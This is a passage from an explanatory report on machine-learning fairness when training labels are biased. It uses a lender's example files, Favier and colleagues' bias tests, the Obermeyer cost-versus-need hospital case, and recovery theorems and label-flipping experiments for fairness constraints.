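The error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. About 88% of one group and 12% of the other have a positive outcome. The score that best predicts the outcome is A + X₂, which looks like profiling because it gives people extra points for belonging to the first group. The score X₂ alone seems fairer, and it satisfies equality of odds.

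In Scenario II, group affects a person's wealth, X₃, and the chance of repaying a loan depends only on wealth:

P(Y = 1 | X₃ = x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2x)).

The best score here is X₃, which fails equality of odds even though judging borrowers by their wealth doesn't seem directly discriminatory. To satisfy that criterion, the lender would have to use X₃ − A, which takes points from the richer group and gives them to the poorer one.

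In each group, wealth in Scenario II is chosen to have the same distribution as A + X₂ in Scenario I. The chance of a positive outcome in Scenario I depends only on A + X₂, by the same formula that links repayment to wealth in Scenario II. The outcome, the group, the best score and the corrected score therefore have the same joint distribution in both scenarios. An oblivious test that rejects the best score as profiling in Scenario I must also reject the use of wealth in Scenario II.

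Recording the features doesn't help much. If X₁ is a stand-in for group, such as the language someone speaks at home, a dataset could contain all three features with X₃ = X₁ + X₂, and both causal graphs would fit it. To choose between them, we need to know what the features mean or run an experiment. For instance, if wealth causes repayment, giving money to randomly chosen applicants would make them more likely to repay.

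The recorded outcome is sound in both scenarios, so the only ambiguity is which score is fair. The problem is worse when the labels may be biased, because the records don't contain Y*.

### Adding a credit grade to the files

Suppose the lender's files also contain a credit grade. As before, 80% of deserving applicants and 20% of undeserving ones in World One have a good grade, whatever their group. The files for group 0 then look like this:

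| Group 0 | Good grade | Poor grade |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 240 | 60 |
| Refused | 260 | 440 |

World Two can produce the same table if the officers are right about everyone and the grade is a poorer guide to merit in group 0. The 300 approved applicants in group 0 are then the deserving ones, and 80% of them have a good grade. The 700 refused applicants are all undeserving, and 37% of them have a good grade, compared with 20% of undeserving applicants in group 1.

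Even with more features, nobody could show from the records alone that some labels are wrong. Any set of records is consistent with Y* = Y for every applicant, in which case all the labels are correct. Refuting that possibility requires an assumption about how merit relates to the features or the group.

One such assumption is that a grade means the same thing in both groups. World Two would then produce 380 good grades in group 0 (240 among the deserving and 140 among the undeserving), while World One would produce 500. The files contain 500, which favours World One. But this rules out distorted grades, as in the biased-feature model, and the lender would need a reason to believe the assumption.

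### What the records can rule out

Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024), in *How to be fair?*, work out what such assumptions imply. They imagine a fair world that meets some fairness condition, and a biasing process that turns it into the recorded data. Under *label bias*, the process changes some people's outcomes and leaves their features alone. Under *selection bias*, it removes some people from the data. In both cases, what happens to a person depends only on their fair outcome and their group:

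change or removal ⊥ X | A, Y*.

They consider two conditions for the fair world. Under the first, the groups have equal fair base rates (Y* ⊥ A). Under the second, people with the same features have the same chance of a positive fair outcome regardless of group (Y* ⊥ A | X). They call the second condition "We're All Equal", but Yeom and Tschantz use that name for the first.

Take label bias in a world with equal fair base rates. Within one group, let s be the share of deserving people whom the record lists as positive, and e the share of undeserving people whom it lists as positive. Among people with features x,

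P(Y = 1 | x) = e + (s − e) × P(Y* = 1 | x).

Assume that s is at least as large as e. The recorded rate at every x then lies between e and s. If M is the highest recorded rate at any x and m is the lowest, s must be at least M and e at most m. The group's recorded base rate p and fair base rate b satisfy

p = s × b + e × (1 − b).

Since the last term can't be negative, p is at least s × b, and therefore at least M × b. This gives an upper limit on b. The same reasoning about recorded negatives gives a lower limit:

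1 − (1 − p)/(1 − m) ≤ b ≤ p/M.

Each group has its own interval. Favier and colleagues prove that if the groups share a fair base rate, their intervals must overlap. Conversely, they prove that for any base rate b in the overlap, some pattern of label errors reproduces the records exactly.

Their two small datasets show the condition at work. Each entry is the number of recorded positives out of the people with that degree.

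| Degree | Dataset A, men | Dataset A, women | Dataset B, men | Dataset B, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 | 10 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Master's | 24 of 32 | 4 of 8 | 20 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Doctorate | 21 of 21 | 6 of 9 | 20 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| All | 45 of 63 | 10 of 37 | 50 of 90 | 40 of 90 |

In Dataset A, the men's lowest rate is 0 and their highest is 1, so both limits on their fair base rate equal their recorded base rate of 5/7 (71%). The women's lowest rate is 0 and their highest is 2/3, so their fair base rate is between 10/37 (27%) and 15/37 (41%). The two ranges don't overlap, so label bias of this kind could not have produced Dataset A from a world with equal base rates.

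In Dataset B, the lowest rate is 1/3 and the highest is 2/3 for both sexes. The men's interval is [1/3, 5/6], the women's is [1/6, 2/3], and the overlap is [1/3, 2/3]. Any fair base rate in this range is possible, and the histories behind them differ a great deal. Here are three that fit, each with 90 men and 90 women:

| Fair base rate | Deserving men recorded positive | Undeserving men recorded positive | Deserving women recorded positive | Undeserving women recorded positive |
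|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 30 of 30 | 20 of 60 | 30 of 30 | 10 of 60 |
| 1/2 | 40 of 45 | 10 of 45 | 35 of 45 | 5 of 45 |
| 2/3 | 50 of 60 | 0 of 30 | 40 of 60 | 0 of 30 |

In the first history, the officers pass over nobody deserving, but they favour undeserving men over undeserving women. In the last, they let nobody undeserving through and pass over twice as many deserving women as deserving men. An employer who knew there was label bias would still not know which kind to correct.

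The results are reversed if the fair world satisfies Y* ⊥ A | X instead. If we plot one group's recorded rate against the other's for each value of x, label bias now makes the points fall on a straight line. In Dataset A, the women's rate is two thirds of the men's for every degree, as it would be if the officers had refused a third of the deserving women at random. The points for Dataset B don't fall on a straight line, because men and women have equal rates at the bachelor's and doctoral levels but not at the master's level.

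Under this second condition, selection bias instead multiplies the *odds* of a positive outcome (positives divided by negatives) by the same factor at every x. Dataset A does not fit this pattern, because the men's odds are three times the women's at the master's level but infinite at the doctoral level, where every man has a positive record. However, Favier and colleagues prove that selection bias can explain any dataset if the condition is equal fair base rates, just as World Four explains the lender's files.

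| Assumed fair world and bias | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Y* ⊥ A, label bias | Impossible | Possible |
| Y* ⊥ A, selection bias | Possible | Possible |
| Y* ⊥ A given X, label bias | Possible | Impossible |
| Y* ⊥ A given X, selection bias | Impossible | Impossible |

So records can sometimes rule out a combination of a fair world and a mechanism, but someone has to choose the fair world first. Passing a test is also weak evidence for a combination. The lender's files with credit grades pass the interval test, with an overlap from 37.5% to 62.5%, but they could also come from World Two, which has no label bias. The straight-line test can't fail on these files, because a grade with two values gives only two points, and a straight line fits any two points.

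The interval test also depends on the assumption that s is at least e, which the proof introduces as if it ruled nothing out. Without it, Dataset A could come from a world in which 5/7 of each sex are deserving, including all 20 women with bachelor's degrees, and the officers refused all 20. The definition of label bias allows this history, though hardly anyone would believe it.

The tests are harder to apply to real data because they need the true recorded rate at every x, and a dataset gives only estimates. With many small categories, the highest observed rate will usually be too high, which makes the interval too narrow and can lead an analyst to reject a true explanation. Favier and colleagues acknowledge that some of their conditions are too strict to use without relaxing them. They also assume that label errors don't depend on features, but Fogliato and colleagues found that arrest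 rates varied with location. If label errors can depend on the features in any way, they could explain any dataset.

### What can serve as ground truth

A trustworthy measurement of the outcome can show which mechanism is at work when the records can't, and it may not require many cases. Suppose the lender picks 20 refused applicants from group 0 at random and reviewers judge them correctly. In World Two, the reviewers would find no one who deserved approval. In World One, where 200 of the 700 refused applicants in group 0 deserved approval, the chance of finding none is about (5/7)²⁰, or one in a thousand.

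*Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) defines ground truth as the true, correctly observed outcome, as opposed to one that a person decided. A blood test can show whether someone has a disease, but a past hiring decision doesn't show whether the applicant was suitable. Whether ground truth is available also depends on how the outcome is defined. A college has no ground truth for whether it should have admitted an applicant, but it can wait to see whether the applicant graduates with high grades.

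Later outcomes like this one are often the best evidence available, but the college learns the grades only of the students it admitted, which is the selective-labels problem again. The decision can also change the outcome. Makhlouf and colleagues describe a deserving borrower who becomes very likely to default because the loan's interest rate is exorbitant. The default is real, and it makes the lender's prejudice look justified. A later outcome may also not measure what its name suggests. Yu, Chakraborty and Menzies (2021), in *FairBalance*, recognise that equality of odds can mislead when labels are biased, so they restrict their experiments to datasets with "truth as labels". One of their examples is whether someone reoffended within two years, which court files usually show only if the person was arrested.

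Audits can check whether a recorded outcome is correct, for instance whether a benefit claim was really fraudulent. Their weakness is usually the choice of whom to audit. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax administration used a system to select parents for checks and falsely accused thousands of them of fraud. Favier and colleagues note that the system's data relied heavily on tips from citizens, who may have been quicker to report foreigners than Dutch people for the same offence. Random audits would avoid this problem, but the auditors would still have to judge each case correctly.

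Expert relabelling, as in the review of the lender's refusals, can fail if the experts share the original decision-makers' bias. Hiding the applicant's group helps, but experts can often guess it, and they still work from the same distorted features. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* (2026) warns that clinicians' diagnostic judgements may also reflect social context or scarce resources more than standard criteria. Instruments can be biased too. The same paper cites pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin and vary in accuracy across racial groups.

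Most often, analysts use a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for the one they care about. A proxy can mislead even when a model predicts it very well. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that adding a feature can improve predictions of arrest while worsening predictions of crime. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, and only one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. Past arrests are a collider, caused by both behaviour and policing, so the person in the heavily policed area has probably committed fewer crimes. That person is still more likely to be arrested again. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, including it in the model raises the risk score of the person who is less likely to reoffend.

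Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that, for suitable models, a feature is better left out if, among people who are alike in the other features, it tends to rise with the proxy but fall with the true outcome, or the reverse. The feature's relationship to the proxy can be estimated from the data, but its relationship to the true outcome usually has to be assumed. When they tested the idea on 25,918 felony arrest cases from an American county, they had to simulate the offences.

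### When cost stood in for need

The best-known case in which a better measurement exposed a biased label comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers use commercial algorithms to choose patients with complex needs for programmes that give them extra attention. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one used across the country. Unlike most outside researchers, they had the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the outcome it was built to predict and separate data on the patients' health.

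The study covered primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. The hospital automatically marked patients above the 97th percentile of the risk score for enrolment in its programme and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration. The researchers compared each patient's score with their insurance costs and with their health in the same year, as measured by diagnoses, laboratory tests and vital signs.

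At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, 26.3% more than the White patients' average of 3.8. The algorithm predicted the cost of care, and the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. In this report's terms, Y was cost and Y* was need. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

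The usual checks would have missed this. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) recounts that the models in this case predicted costs equally well for both groups. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that conventional tests of validity would have approved cost as a measure. A parity test would have misled an auditor into concluding that the algorithm favoured Black patients, who made up about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those selected.

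The count of chronic illnesses is also a proxy, because an illness enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it. Black patients averaged 4.31 outpatient visits a year and White patients 4.94, so doctors had fewer chances to diagnose Black patients. If that affected the count, the real gap in need was probably larger than the measured one. Laboratory results support this; average blood sugar over recent months, for example, was higher among Black patients. Even an accurate measure of illness might not identify the patients who would benefit most from extra care, because they may not be the sickest. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that health systems assume they are.

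The researchers also retrained the algorithm using health data, which reduced the bias by 84%, according to PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow up care in hospitals is racially biased*. The reduction came from changing the label, without any fairness constraint.

Finding the better label may not require much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tests AEquity, a method that looks for bias by comparing how readily a model learns an outcome in each group. The study used a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, and labelled them by total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions. It reports that AEquity can identify the least biased of these outcomes from samples this small. However, the method can only choose among recorded outcomes, so it could not have offered a better label to a hospital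 that had recorded only costs.

### Parity as a substitute for a trusted label

Makhlouf and colleagues consider statistical parity suitable when the label is untrustworthy because it was measured in a flawed or biased way. When ground truth exists, they advise against parity, because it often conflicts with that truth, and recommend equality of odds. For COMPAS, they reason that police watch minority groups more closely, so arrests overstate those groups' offending. If they lacked the information to correct for this, they would treat all groups as equally likely to reoffend.

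The second half of this advice is sound as long as the ground truth is complete. But one of their examples of a setting with ground truth is stop-and-frisk, in which American police stop and search people in the street. A search may show reliably whether someone was carrying a weapon, but nobody knows what the people the police didn't stop were carrying. Equality of odds among those stopped could therefore mislead us about everyone else.

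The first half also requires the fair outcome to be independent of group, because otherwise parity doesn't follow from equality of odds on Y*. Learning that Y is biased doesn't establish this independence. In Obermeyer's hospital, for example, the label was untrustworthy and the groups had different needs. Makhlouf and colleagues partly anticipate such cases in a footnote, where they call parity meaningless for predicting disease or child maltreatment.

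Official guidance can also lead auditors to use parity. Bargh and colleagues report that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights recommends a form of parity for assessing profiling algorithms and doesn't explicitly mention error rates. An auditor who applied parity to the hospital's programme would have cut the share of places going to Black patients from 17.7% to about 12%, although the evidence on illness supported 46.5%.

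## What do fairness constraints achieve when the training labels are biased?

A lender with biased records might train on them anyway and add a fairness constraint, hoping to offset the bias. The training program then looks for the rule with the fewest errors on the records, but considers only rules that satisfy the chosen criterion on those records.

A criterion that holds on Y can also hold on Y* even when the program has not found the best classifier for Y*, meaning the one that makes the fewest mistakes about who deserves approval. For example, a lender that refuses everybody satisfies parity and equality of odds on any outcome, but its classifier is useless.

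### When only deserving people lose their positive labels

In World One, the officers' only mistake was to refuse deserving people in group 0. Let ν be the share of these people they refused, here 40%, and assume that the mistakes were unrelated to the applicants' features. Everyone in group 0 with a positive record then deserves it, and these people are a random sample of the deserving. A classifier that works from the features will approve the same share of the sample as of all deserving people:

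P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y* = 1, A = 0).

The measured true positive rate is therefore correct, apart from sampling error, and the lender doesn't need to know ν. Since group 1's records are accurate, equal opportunity on Y is the same condition as equal opportunity on Y*.

The recorded negatives in group 0 are a mixture of undeserving people and deserving people whom the officers refused. If w is the share of deserving people in this mixture and b is the fair base rate, then

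measured FPR = (1 − w) × true FPR + w × true TPR, where w = bν / (1 − b + bν).

In World One, w is 2/7. Any informative classifier approves deserving people more often than undeserving ones, so its measured false positive rate in group 0 is too high. Equality of odds on Y therefore differs from equality of odds on Y*.

The derivation assumes that predictions don't depend on the officers' mistakes, which is false for a classifier that has memorised its training records. In World One, for example, a classifier that copies the record satisfies equal opportunity on Y but not on Y*. The lender should measure true positive rates on records that the program did not train on.

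The assumption about features matters too. Suppose the officers refused all 100 deserving people in group 0 with poor credit grades and 100 of the 400 with good grades. The 300 approved applicants in group 0 then all have good grades. A classifier that approves applicants with good grades has a measured true positive rate of 100% in group 0 and 80% in group 1, although the true rate is 80% in both. To equalise the measured rates, the lender would have to refuse some applicants with good grades in group 0 or approve some with poor grades in group 1.

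If officers also approve undeserving people, the measured true positive rate becomes a mixture as well. In World Three, the mixtures have the same proportions in both groups. If the mistakes are also unrelated to features, a classifier that works from features satisfies equality of odds on Y exactly when it satisfies it on Y*. This supports del Barrio and colleagues' argument for using equality of odds when decisions are biased, but the argument depends on their condition Y* ⊥ A | Y, which holds in World Three only by coincidence.

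### Can a constraint lead to the best classifier?

*Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) examines when constrained training finds the best classifier for the true outcome. In its model, each group has its own best classifier, and the two may differ, for instance because different features indicate merit in each group. Both classifiers approve the same share p of their group and are wrong about each person with the same probability η < 1/2. The groups therefore have equal fair base rates, and the two classifiers together satisfy equal opportunity on Y*.

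Bias then enters the data for group 0, which makes up a share r of the population. Deserving members of the group stay in the data with probability β₊ and undeserving ones with probability β₋. Each deserving person who stays gets a negative label with probability ν.

The lender's files with credit grades fit this model. In both groups, half the people have good grades, and 80% of them are deserving, compared with 20% of people with poor grades. The best rule is to approve people with good grades, so p is 0.5 and η is 0.2. Nobody is missing, ν is 0.4, and r is 0.5. The next table shows what the program would choose under each constraint if it had access to group membership and could approve people at random where necessary.

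| Constraint on Y | Approved in group 1 | Approved in group 0 | Errors on the records | Mistakes about merit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Good grades | Nobody | 500 | 700 |
| Equal opportunity | Good grades | Good grades | 520 | 400 |
| Statistical parity | Good grades | Good grades | 520 | 400 |
| Equality of odds | 94% of good grades, 23% of poor grades | Good grades | 606 | 486 |

Without a constraint, the program refuses everyone in group 0, because the officers refused 260 of the group's 500 people with good grades. Under equal opportunity, the program could refuse all of group 0 only by refusing all of group 1 too, which would cause 800 errors on the records. It therefore makes 20 more errors on the records than the unconstrained program, but 300 fewer mistakes about merit.

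Equality of odds rules out the best classifier because its measured false positive rate is 20% in group 1 and 37% in group 0. To make the measured rates match, the program approves more undeserving people in group 1, the favoured group. The true false positive rate is then 37% in group 1 and 20% in group 0, so undeserving people in group 1 are almost twice as likely to get a loan as those in group 0.

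(A lender with these files could also recover the best rule by hiding group membership from the program or by training it on group 1 alone, because the same rule is best for both groups. Blum and Stangl's result is more useful when the groups need different rules.)

Their main theorem gives two conditions under which equal opportunity leads to the best classifier, given unlimited data:

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0,

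(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0.

The proof first shows that the best classifier satisfies equal opportunity on the biased data. It then takes any other pair of rules that satisfies the constraint and, without increasing the recorded errors, changes each rule so that it differs from the best classifier only by approving too many people or only by approving too few. The constraint forces these differences to be equally large in both groups. Recorded error changes linearly with the size of the difference, so the minimum must lie at one end: the best classifier, refusing everyone, or approving everyone. The first condition means that the best classifier has fewer recorded errors than refusing everyone, and the second that it has fewer than approving everyone.

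If nobody is missing from the data, the second condition always holds, and the first simplifies to

ν < (1 − 2η) / (2r(1 − η)).

The condition for an unconstrained program that sees group membership is the same inequality without the r. The constraint therefore multiplies the tolerable rate of mislabelling by 1/r, which raises the lender's limit from 37.5% to 75%. If group 0 is at most a third of the population and η is below a quarter, equal opportunity works for any ν below 1 and any rates of missing people, as long as some people of each kind remain. A small group 0 helps because the accurate data on group 1 then dominate the choice of rule.

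### Missing people and the case against parity

Blum and Stangl reject statistical parity because of an example in which some people are missing from the data. Half of each group is deserving, and the features perfectly identify who is deserving, but half of the deserving people in group 0 are missing. The best classifier approves half of group 1 but only a third of the people who remain in group 0. A program that enforces parity on this data therefore cannot choose that classifier. Equality of odds does allow it, as in the laboratory example of selection on the outcome.

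The example doesn't support their further claim that parity has similar limitations when labels are biased. Changing a label removes nobody from the data, so the best classifier still approves the same share of each group. In the lender's files, parity leads to the same rule as equal opportunity. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2024) gives conditions under which parity recovers the best classifier. If nobody is missing from the data, these reduce to the conditions for equal opportunity.

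Their theorem about parity also covers data with missing people, but in that case it can't be right if the program enforces parity on the biased data. Blum and Stangl's example satisfies the theorem's conditions, yet the best classifier in that example fails parity.

All these results assume that the most accurate classifier already satisfies the constraint when measured against the fair outcome. The lender who approved only steady earners failed equal opportunity even on sound records, so the constraint would rule out that lender's most accurate policy with or without label bias. There may still be good reasons to impose the constraint in that case, but it would not recover the most accurate classifier.

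### A rule can be fair and still too strict

Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, mostly study whether a classifier that meets a fairness criterion on Y also meets it on Y*. They imagine a firm that gives each person a score and accepts everyone above a cut-off, which may differ by group. The firm gains from accepting qualified people and loses from accepting unqualified ones. Fair base rates may also differ by group.

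When some qualified people in group 0 have negative labels, Liao and Naghizadeh prove that parity and equal true positive rates still hold on the fair outcome, but equal false positive rates don't. They also prove that the cut-offs rise for both groups under each of these constraints. Under parity or equal true positive rates, the firm's profit is usually lower than it would have been with accurate labels, and never higher.

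This may seem to contradict Blum and Stangl, whose constrained program recovers the best classifier exactly. The difference lies in how the features relate to merit. Let s be a person's true chance of deserving approval, given their features, and suppose s has the same distribution in both groups. Parity and equal opportunity then both require a common cut-off t. Approving someone at the cut-off is right with probability t and wrong with probability 1 − t, for an expected gain of 2t − 1 correct decisions. In group 0, the records understate the chance as (1 − ν)t. The program sets the cut-off where the average recorded gain is zero:

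(1 − r)(2t − 1) + r(2(1 − ν)t − 1) = 0, so t = 1 / (2(1 − rν)).

The best cut-off for accuracy is 0.5, but with r = 0.5 and ν = 0.4, the program's cut-off is 0.625. In Blum and Stangl's model with η = 0.2, both cut-offs classify everyone the same way, because everyone's chance is either 0.2 or 0.8. When nobody is missing, their condition for recovery is equivalent to t < 1 − η.

Suppose instead that chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The higher cut-off then excludes people in both groups whose chances lie between 0.5 and 0.625. Here are the expected mistakes about merit per 1,000 applicants, with equally large groups:

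| Training | Cut-off in group 1 | Cut-off in group 0 | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate labels | 0.50 | 0.50 | 250 |
| Biased labels, parity or equal opportunity | 0.625 | 0.625 | 266 |
| Biased labels, no constraint | 0.50 | 0.83 | 306 |

The constraint makes the decisions fair and removes most of the extra mistakes. But it shifts some of the mistakes to group 1, whose labels were accurate.

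Sharma and Deshpande explain why this happens in their proofs. The kinds of bias they study change each person's chance of a positive record but not how people rank within their group. The bias therefore affects an unrestricted classifier only by moving its cut-offs, which is harmless if no one's chance lies between the old and new cut-offs.

They use this to extend the theorem in several ways, one of which lets the best classifier's error rate vary from person to person, up to a limit below one half. They infer that this classifier satisfies equal opportunity from equal approval rates and equal fair base rates, but those two conditions don't guarantee it. For example, the features might reveal merit perfectly in group 1 but be wrong about 20% of people in group 0. If half of each group is deserving and the best classifier approves half of each group, its true positive rates would be 100%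 in group 1 and 80% in group 0. The extension therefore needs equal true positive rates as a further assumption, which excludes cases where a test works less well for group 0.

Another extension lets the classifier refer uncertain cases to a person, with a penalty of δ for each referral. The best policy is to approve people whose chance is at least 1 − δ, refuse those whose chance is at most δ, and refer everyone in between. If this policy satisfies equal opportunity among the people it approves or refuses, then under Blum and Stangl's conditions, with δ in place of η, the program trained on biased data makes the same decisions about all of them. In the evenly spread example, a δ of 0.35 would be enough, but the lender would have to refer 30% of applicants.

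A third extension restricts the program to a limited family of rules, as is the case for most real programs. It requires the best rule in the family to remain the best after small distortions of the data, up to size ε. If the only bias is mislabelling, the conditions reduce to ε ≥ rν. The lender in World One would need a rule that remains the best after distortions of size 0.2.

Sharma and Deshpande also consider recurring bias, such as when a lender repeatedly relabels the same data through a prejudiced process. If each round changes 20% of the remaining positive labels in group 0, six rounds change 74% in total and seven change 79%. The limit in the credit-grade example was 75%, so equal opportunity would fail after the seventh round.

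### Mistakes in favour of group 1 and faulty features

Prejudiced officers may also favour group 1 by approving undeserving people there. When they do, group 1's recorded negatives are a random sample of the undeserving, so the measured false positive rate is correct, but its recorded positives include both deserving and undeserving people. Liao and Naghizadeh show that in this case, parity and equal false positive rates also hold for the fair outcome if they hold on the recorded labels, but equal true positive rates generally don't.

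| What is wrong with the training data | Parity | Equal true positive rates | Equal false positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deserving people in group 0 have negative labels | Carries over | Carries over | Fails |
| Undeserving people in group 1 have positive labels | Carries over | Fails | Carries over |
| Both kinds of mislabelling | Carries over | Fails | Fails |
| Data on group 0 are missing at rates that depend on merit | Fails | Carries over | Carries over |

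The entries for true and false positive rates assume that label errors are unrelated to features among people of the same merit and group. Parity carries over under any pattern of mislabelling because it doesn't use labels. This doesn't make parity the right target when the groups differ in merit, as in World Two. Even when it is the right target, the program still uses the biased labels to choose among the rules that satisfy it.

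Errors in the features are harder to handle. Liao and Naghizadeh find that none of the three criteria generally carries over when training scores understate group 0's qualifications. Equal false positive rates do carry over if the errors affect only qualified people, and equal true positive rates do if the errors affect only unqualified people. They assume that a rule learned from faulty scores is applied to people with accurate scores. If the lender instead keeps using the same faulty test, new applicants' scores will have the same distribution as the training scores, and all three criteria will carry over as long as the outcome is sound. The lender will still make the mistakes that the test causes.

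### Experiments with deliberately changed labels

To test these predictions, researchers usually take an existing dataset, treat its labels as correct, and change some of them before training. They then evaluate the classifier on unchanged labels. They know exactly what bias they added, but the original labels may already have been biased, as Liao and Naghizadeh acknowledge.

Their first experiment uses American credit scores, with repayment rates for Black and White borrowers at each score. They assume that a default costs the lender ten times as much as a repaid loan earns, so a loan is worthwhile only if the chance of repayment is at least 10/11, or about 91%. If more than 9% of good Black borrowers have negative labels, the estimated chance of repayment is below this threshold at every score in that group, and an unconstrained lender refuses everyone in it. Every fairness constraint they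 tested prevented this exclusion. Under a constraint meant to equalise false positive rates, the gap in those rates grew from less than 1 percentage point to about 4.

On two other datasets, they trained a logistic regression under each constraint and fitted a straight line relating the constraint's violation to the share of changed labels. In Adult, the census income dataset, group 0 is women. In German Credit, the task is to predict good credit risks and group 0 is people under 30. A slope of 0.5 means the violation grows by about 5 points for every 10% of labels changed.

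| Dataset and labels changed | Parity | Equal TPR | Equal FPR | Equality of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: positives in group 0 | −0.007 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.056 |
| Adult: negatives in group 1 | 0.001 | 0.544 | 0.028 | 0.575 |
| Adult: both | 0.004 | 0.572 | 0.101 | 0.556 |
| German Credit: positives in group 0 | −0.015 | 0.068 | 0.187 | 0.131 |
| German Credit: negatives in group 1 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.166 |
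| German Credit: both | 0.027 | 0.144 | 0.350 | 0.315 |

Parity is robust throughout, and equality of odds does worst when the false labels favour men in Adult, because those errors make up a larger share of the recorded class they enter. About 11% of women and 31% of men in Adult have high incomes. Changing 20% of the women's positive labels to negative makes only 2.5% of their recorded negatives wrong, while changing 20% of the men's negative labels to positive makes 31% of their recorded positives wrong. The damage therefore depends on how common each outcome is, as well as on the rate of mislabelling.

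In one exception to the theory, changing negative labels in group 1 of German Credit hardly made the two groups' true positive rates less equal. The researchers point out that few older applicants in this dataset are bad risks and that both groups' true positive rates were already high, so there was little room for a violation to grow.

*On Recovering Fair and Accurate Classifiers with Imperfect Distributions* (Sharma, doctoral thesis, August 2026) includes the recovery theorems and a broader experiment. The experiment tests nine methods for making classifiers fairer on four real datasets and one synthetic one. The training data had either up to 90% of group 0's positive labels changed or one of 100 combinations of missing positives and negatives. Many methods became less fair as the bias grew, and ordinary logistic regression was often fairer than several of them.

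Three methods stayed stable. Two of them weight training examples differently, and the third, exponentiated gradient, enforces a constraint by choosing at random among several classifiers. On COMPAS, averaged over the combinations of missing people, exponentiated gradient had an error rate of 33.3% and a gap in true positive rates of 2.9 points, compared with 32.4% and 12.6 points for ordinary logistic regression. A version that uses a single classifier had an average gap of 16.3 points. The choice of algorithm can therefore matter as much as the choice of criterion. The theory leaves out this effect because it assumes that the program always finds the best rule the constraint allows.

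Exponentiated gradient enforced equality of odds in this experiment. It did well when people were missing from the data, which is consistent with Blum and Stangl's theorem, but its stability when labels were changed is more surprising. Sharma calls a method stable if its error and unfairness change little as the bias grows, which is a weaker property than finding the best classifier. The thesis gives no theoretical explanation for the method's stability.

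For comparison, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, changed positive labels in the disadvantaged group and trained classifiers without any fairness constraint. They left group membership out of the inputs and measured how well the other features predicted it, from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect). The last four columns show the gap in true positive rates on unchanged labels, in percentage points.

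| Dataset and attribute | How well features reveal the group | No labels changed | 20% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, sex | 1.00 | 1 | 9 | 40 | 48 |
| Adult, sex | 0.93 | 8 | 21 | 52 | 55 |
| German Credit, age | 0.79 | 7 | 10 | 22 | 25 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.69 | 17 | 21 | 21 | 15 |
| Folktables (employment), race | 0.68 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 9 |

Label bias did the most damage where the features revealed the group. A classifier that can tell the groups apart can learn to refuse one of them, as the unconstrained program did with the credit-grade files. If it can't, the false labels lower its estimates for similar people in both groups. In Folktables and COMPAS, the true positive rate of the advantaged group fell too. Hiding the group then works somewhat like a fairness constraint, because it spreads the effect of the false labels across both groups.

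Ceccon and colleagues warn that label bias may go undetected when the test labels have the same bias as the training labels. That is a serious risk in general, but their experiment is an exception for equal opportunity. They changed positive labels at random, so the remaining positives were a representative sample of the original ones. An auditor with similarly biased test labels would still have seen an equal-opportunity gap of about 52 points in Adult after 80% of these labels had changed. The auditor would have missed it only if no positive labels remained or if the audit had measured overall accuracy instead.

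Errors in real labels may depend more on the features. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) studies models trained to mark which pixels of an image belong to an object when the training annotations systematically leave out some of those pixels. On a dataset of celebrity faces, a fairness penalty, adversarial training and aligning the groups' internal representations gave little or no improvement. Only one method in the comparison consistently reduced the true performance gap. The recovery theorems don't cover errors like these, because the pixels that keep their labels need not be a random sample of the object.

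## How can a model estimate a fair outcome that was never recorded?

A fairness constraint leaves biased labels in place and limits what a classifier may learn from them. Other methods try to repair the labels. They start with an assumption about how the recorded outcome Y arises from the fair outcome Y* and group membership A. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that each person's fair outcome is positive, and the developer uses these probabilities to train or audit a classifier.

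Take the lender's files with credit grades, and suppose we know that the officers refused 40% of deserving applicants in group 0 at random and approved nobody undeserving. They approved 240 of the group's 500 applicants with good grades, or 48%. Since only 60% of deserving applicants got through, 0.48 / 0.6 = 80% of the people with good grades must be deserving. For a refused applicant in group 0 with a good grade, Bayes' rule gives

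P(Y* = 1 | refused, good grade) = (0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.62.

The same calculation for a poor grade gives 0.09. The officers refused 260 people with good grades and 440 with poor ones, so we expect 160 + 40 = 200 deserving people among those refused. This is the right number for World One, but we still don't know which 200 they are.

More generally, if errors don't depend on features among people of the same merit and group, we can rearrange the earlier formula for recorded rates, in which s and e are the shares of a group's deserving and undeserving people with positive records:

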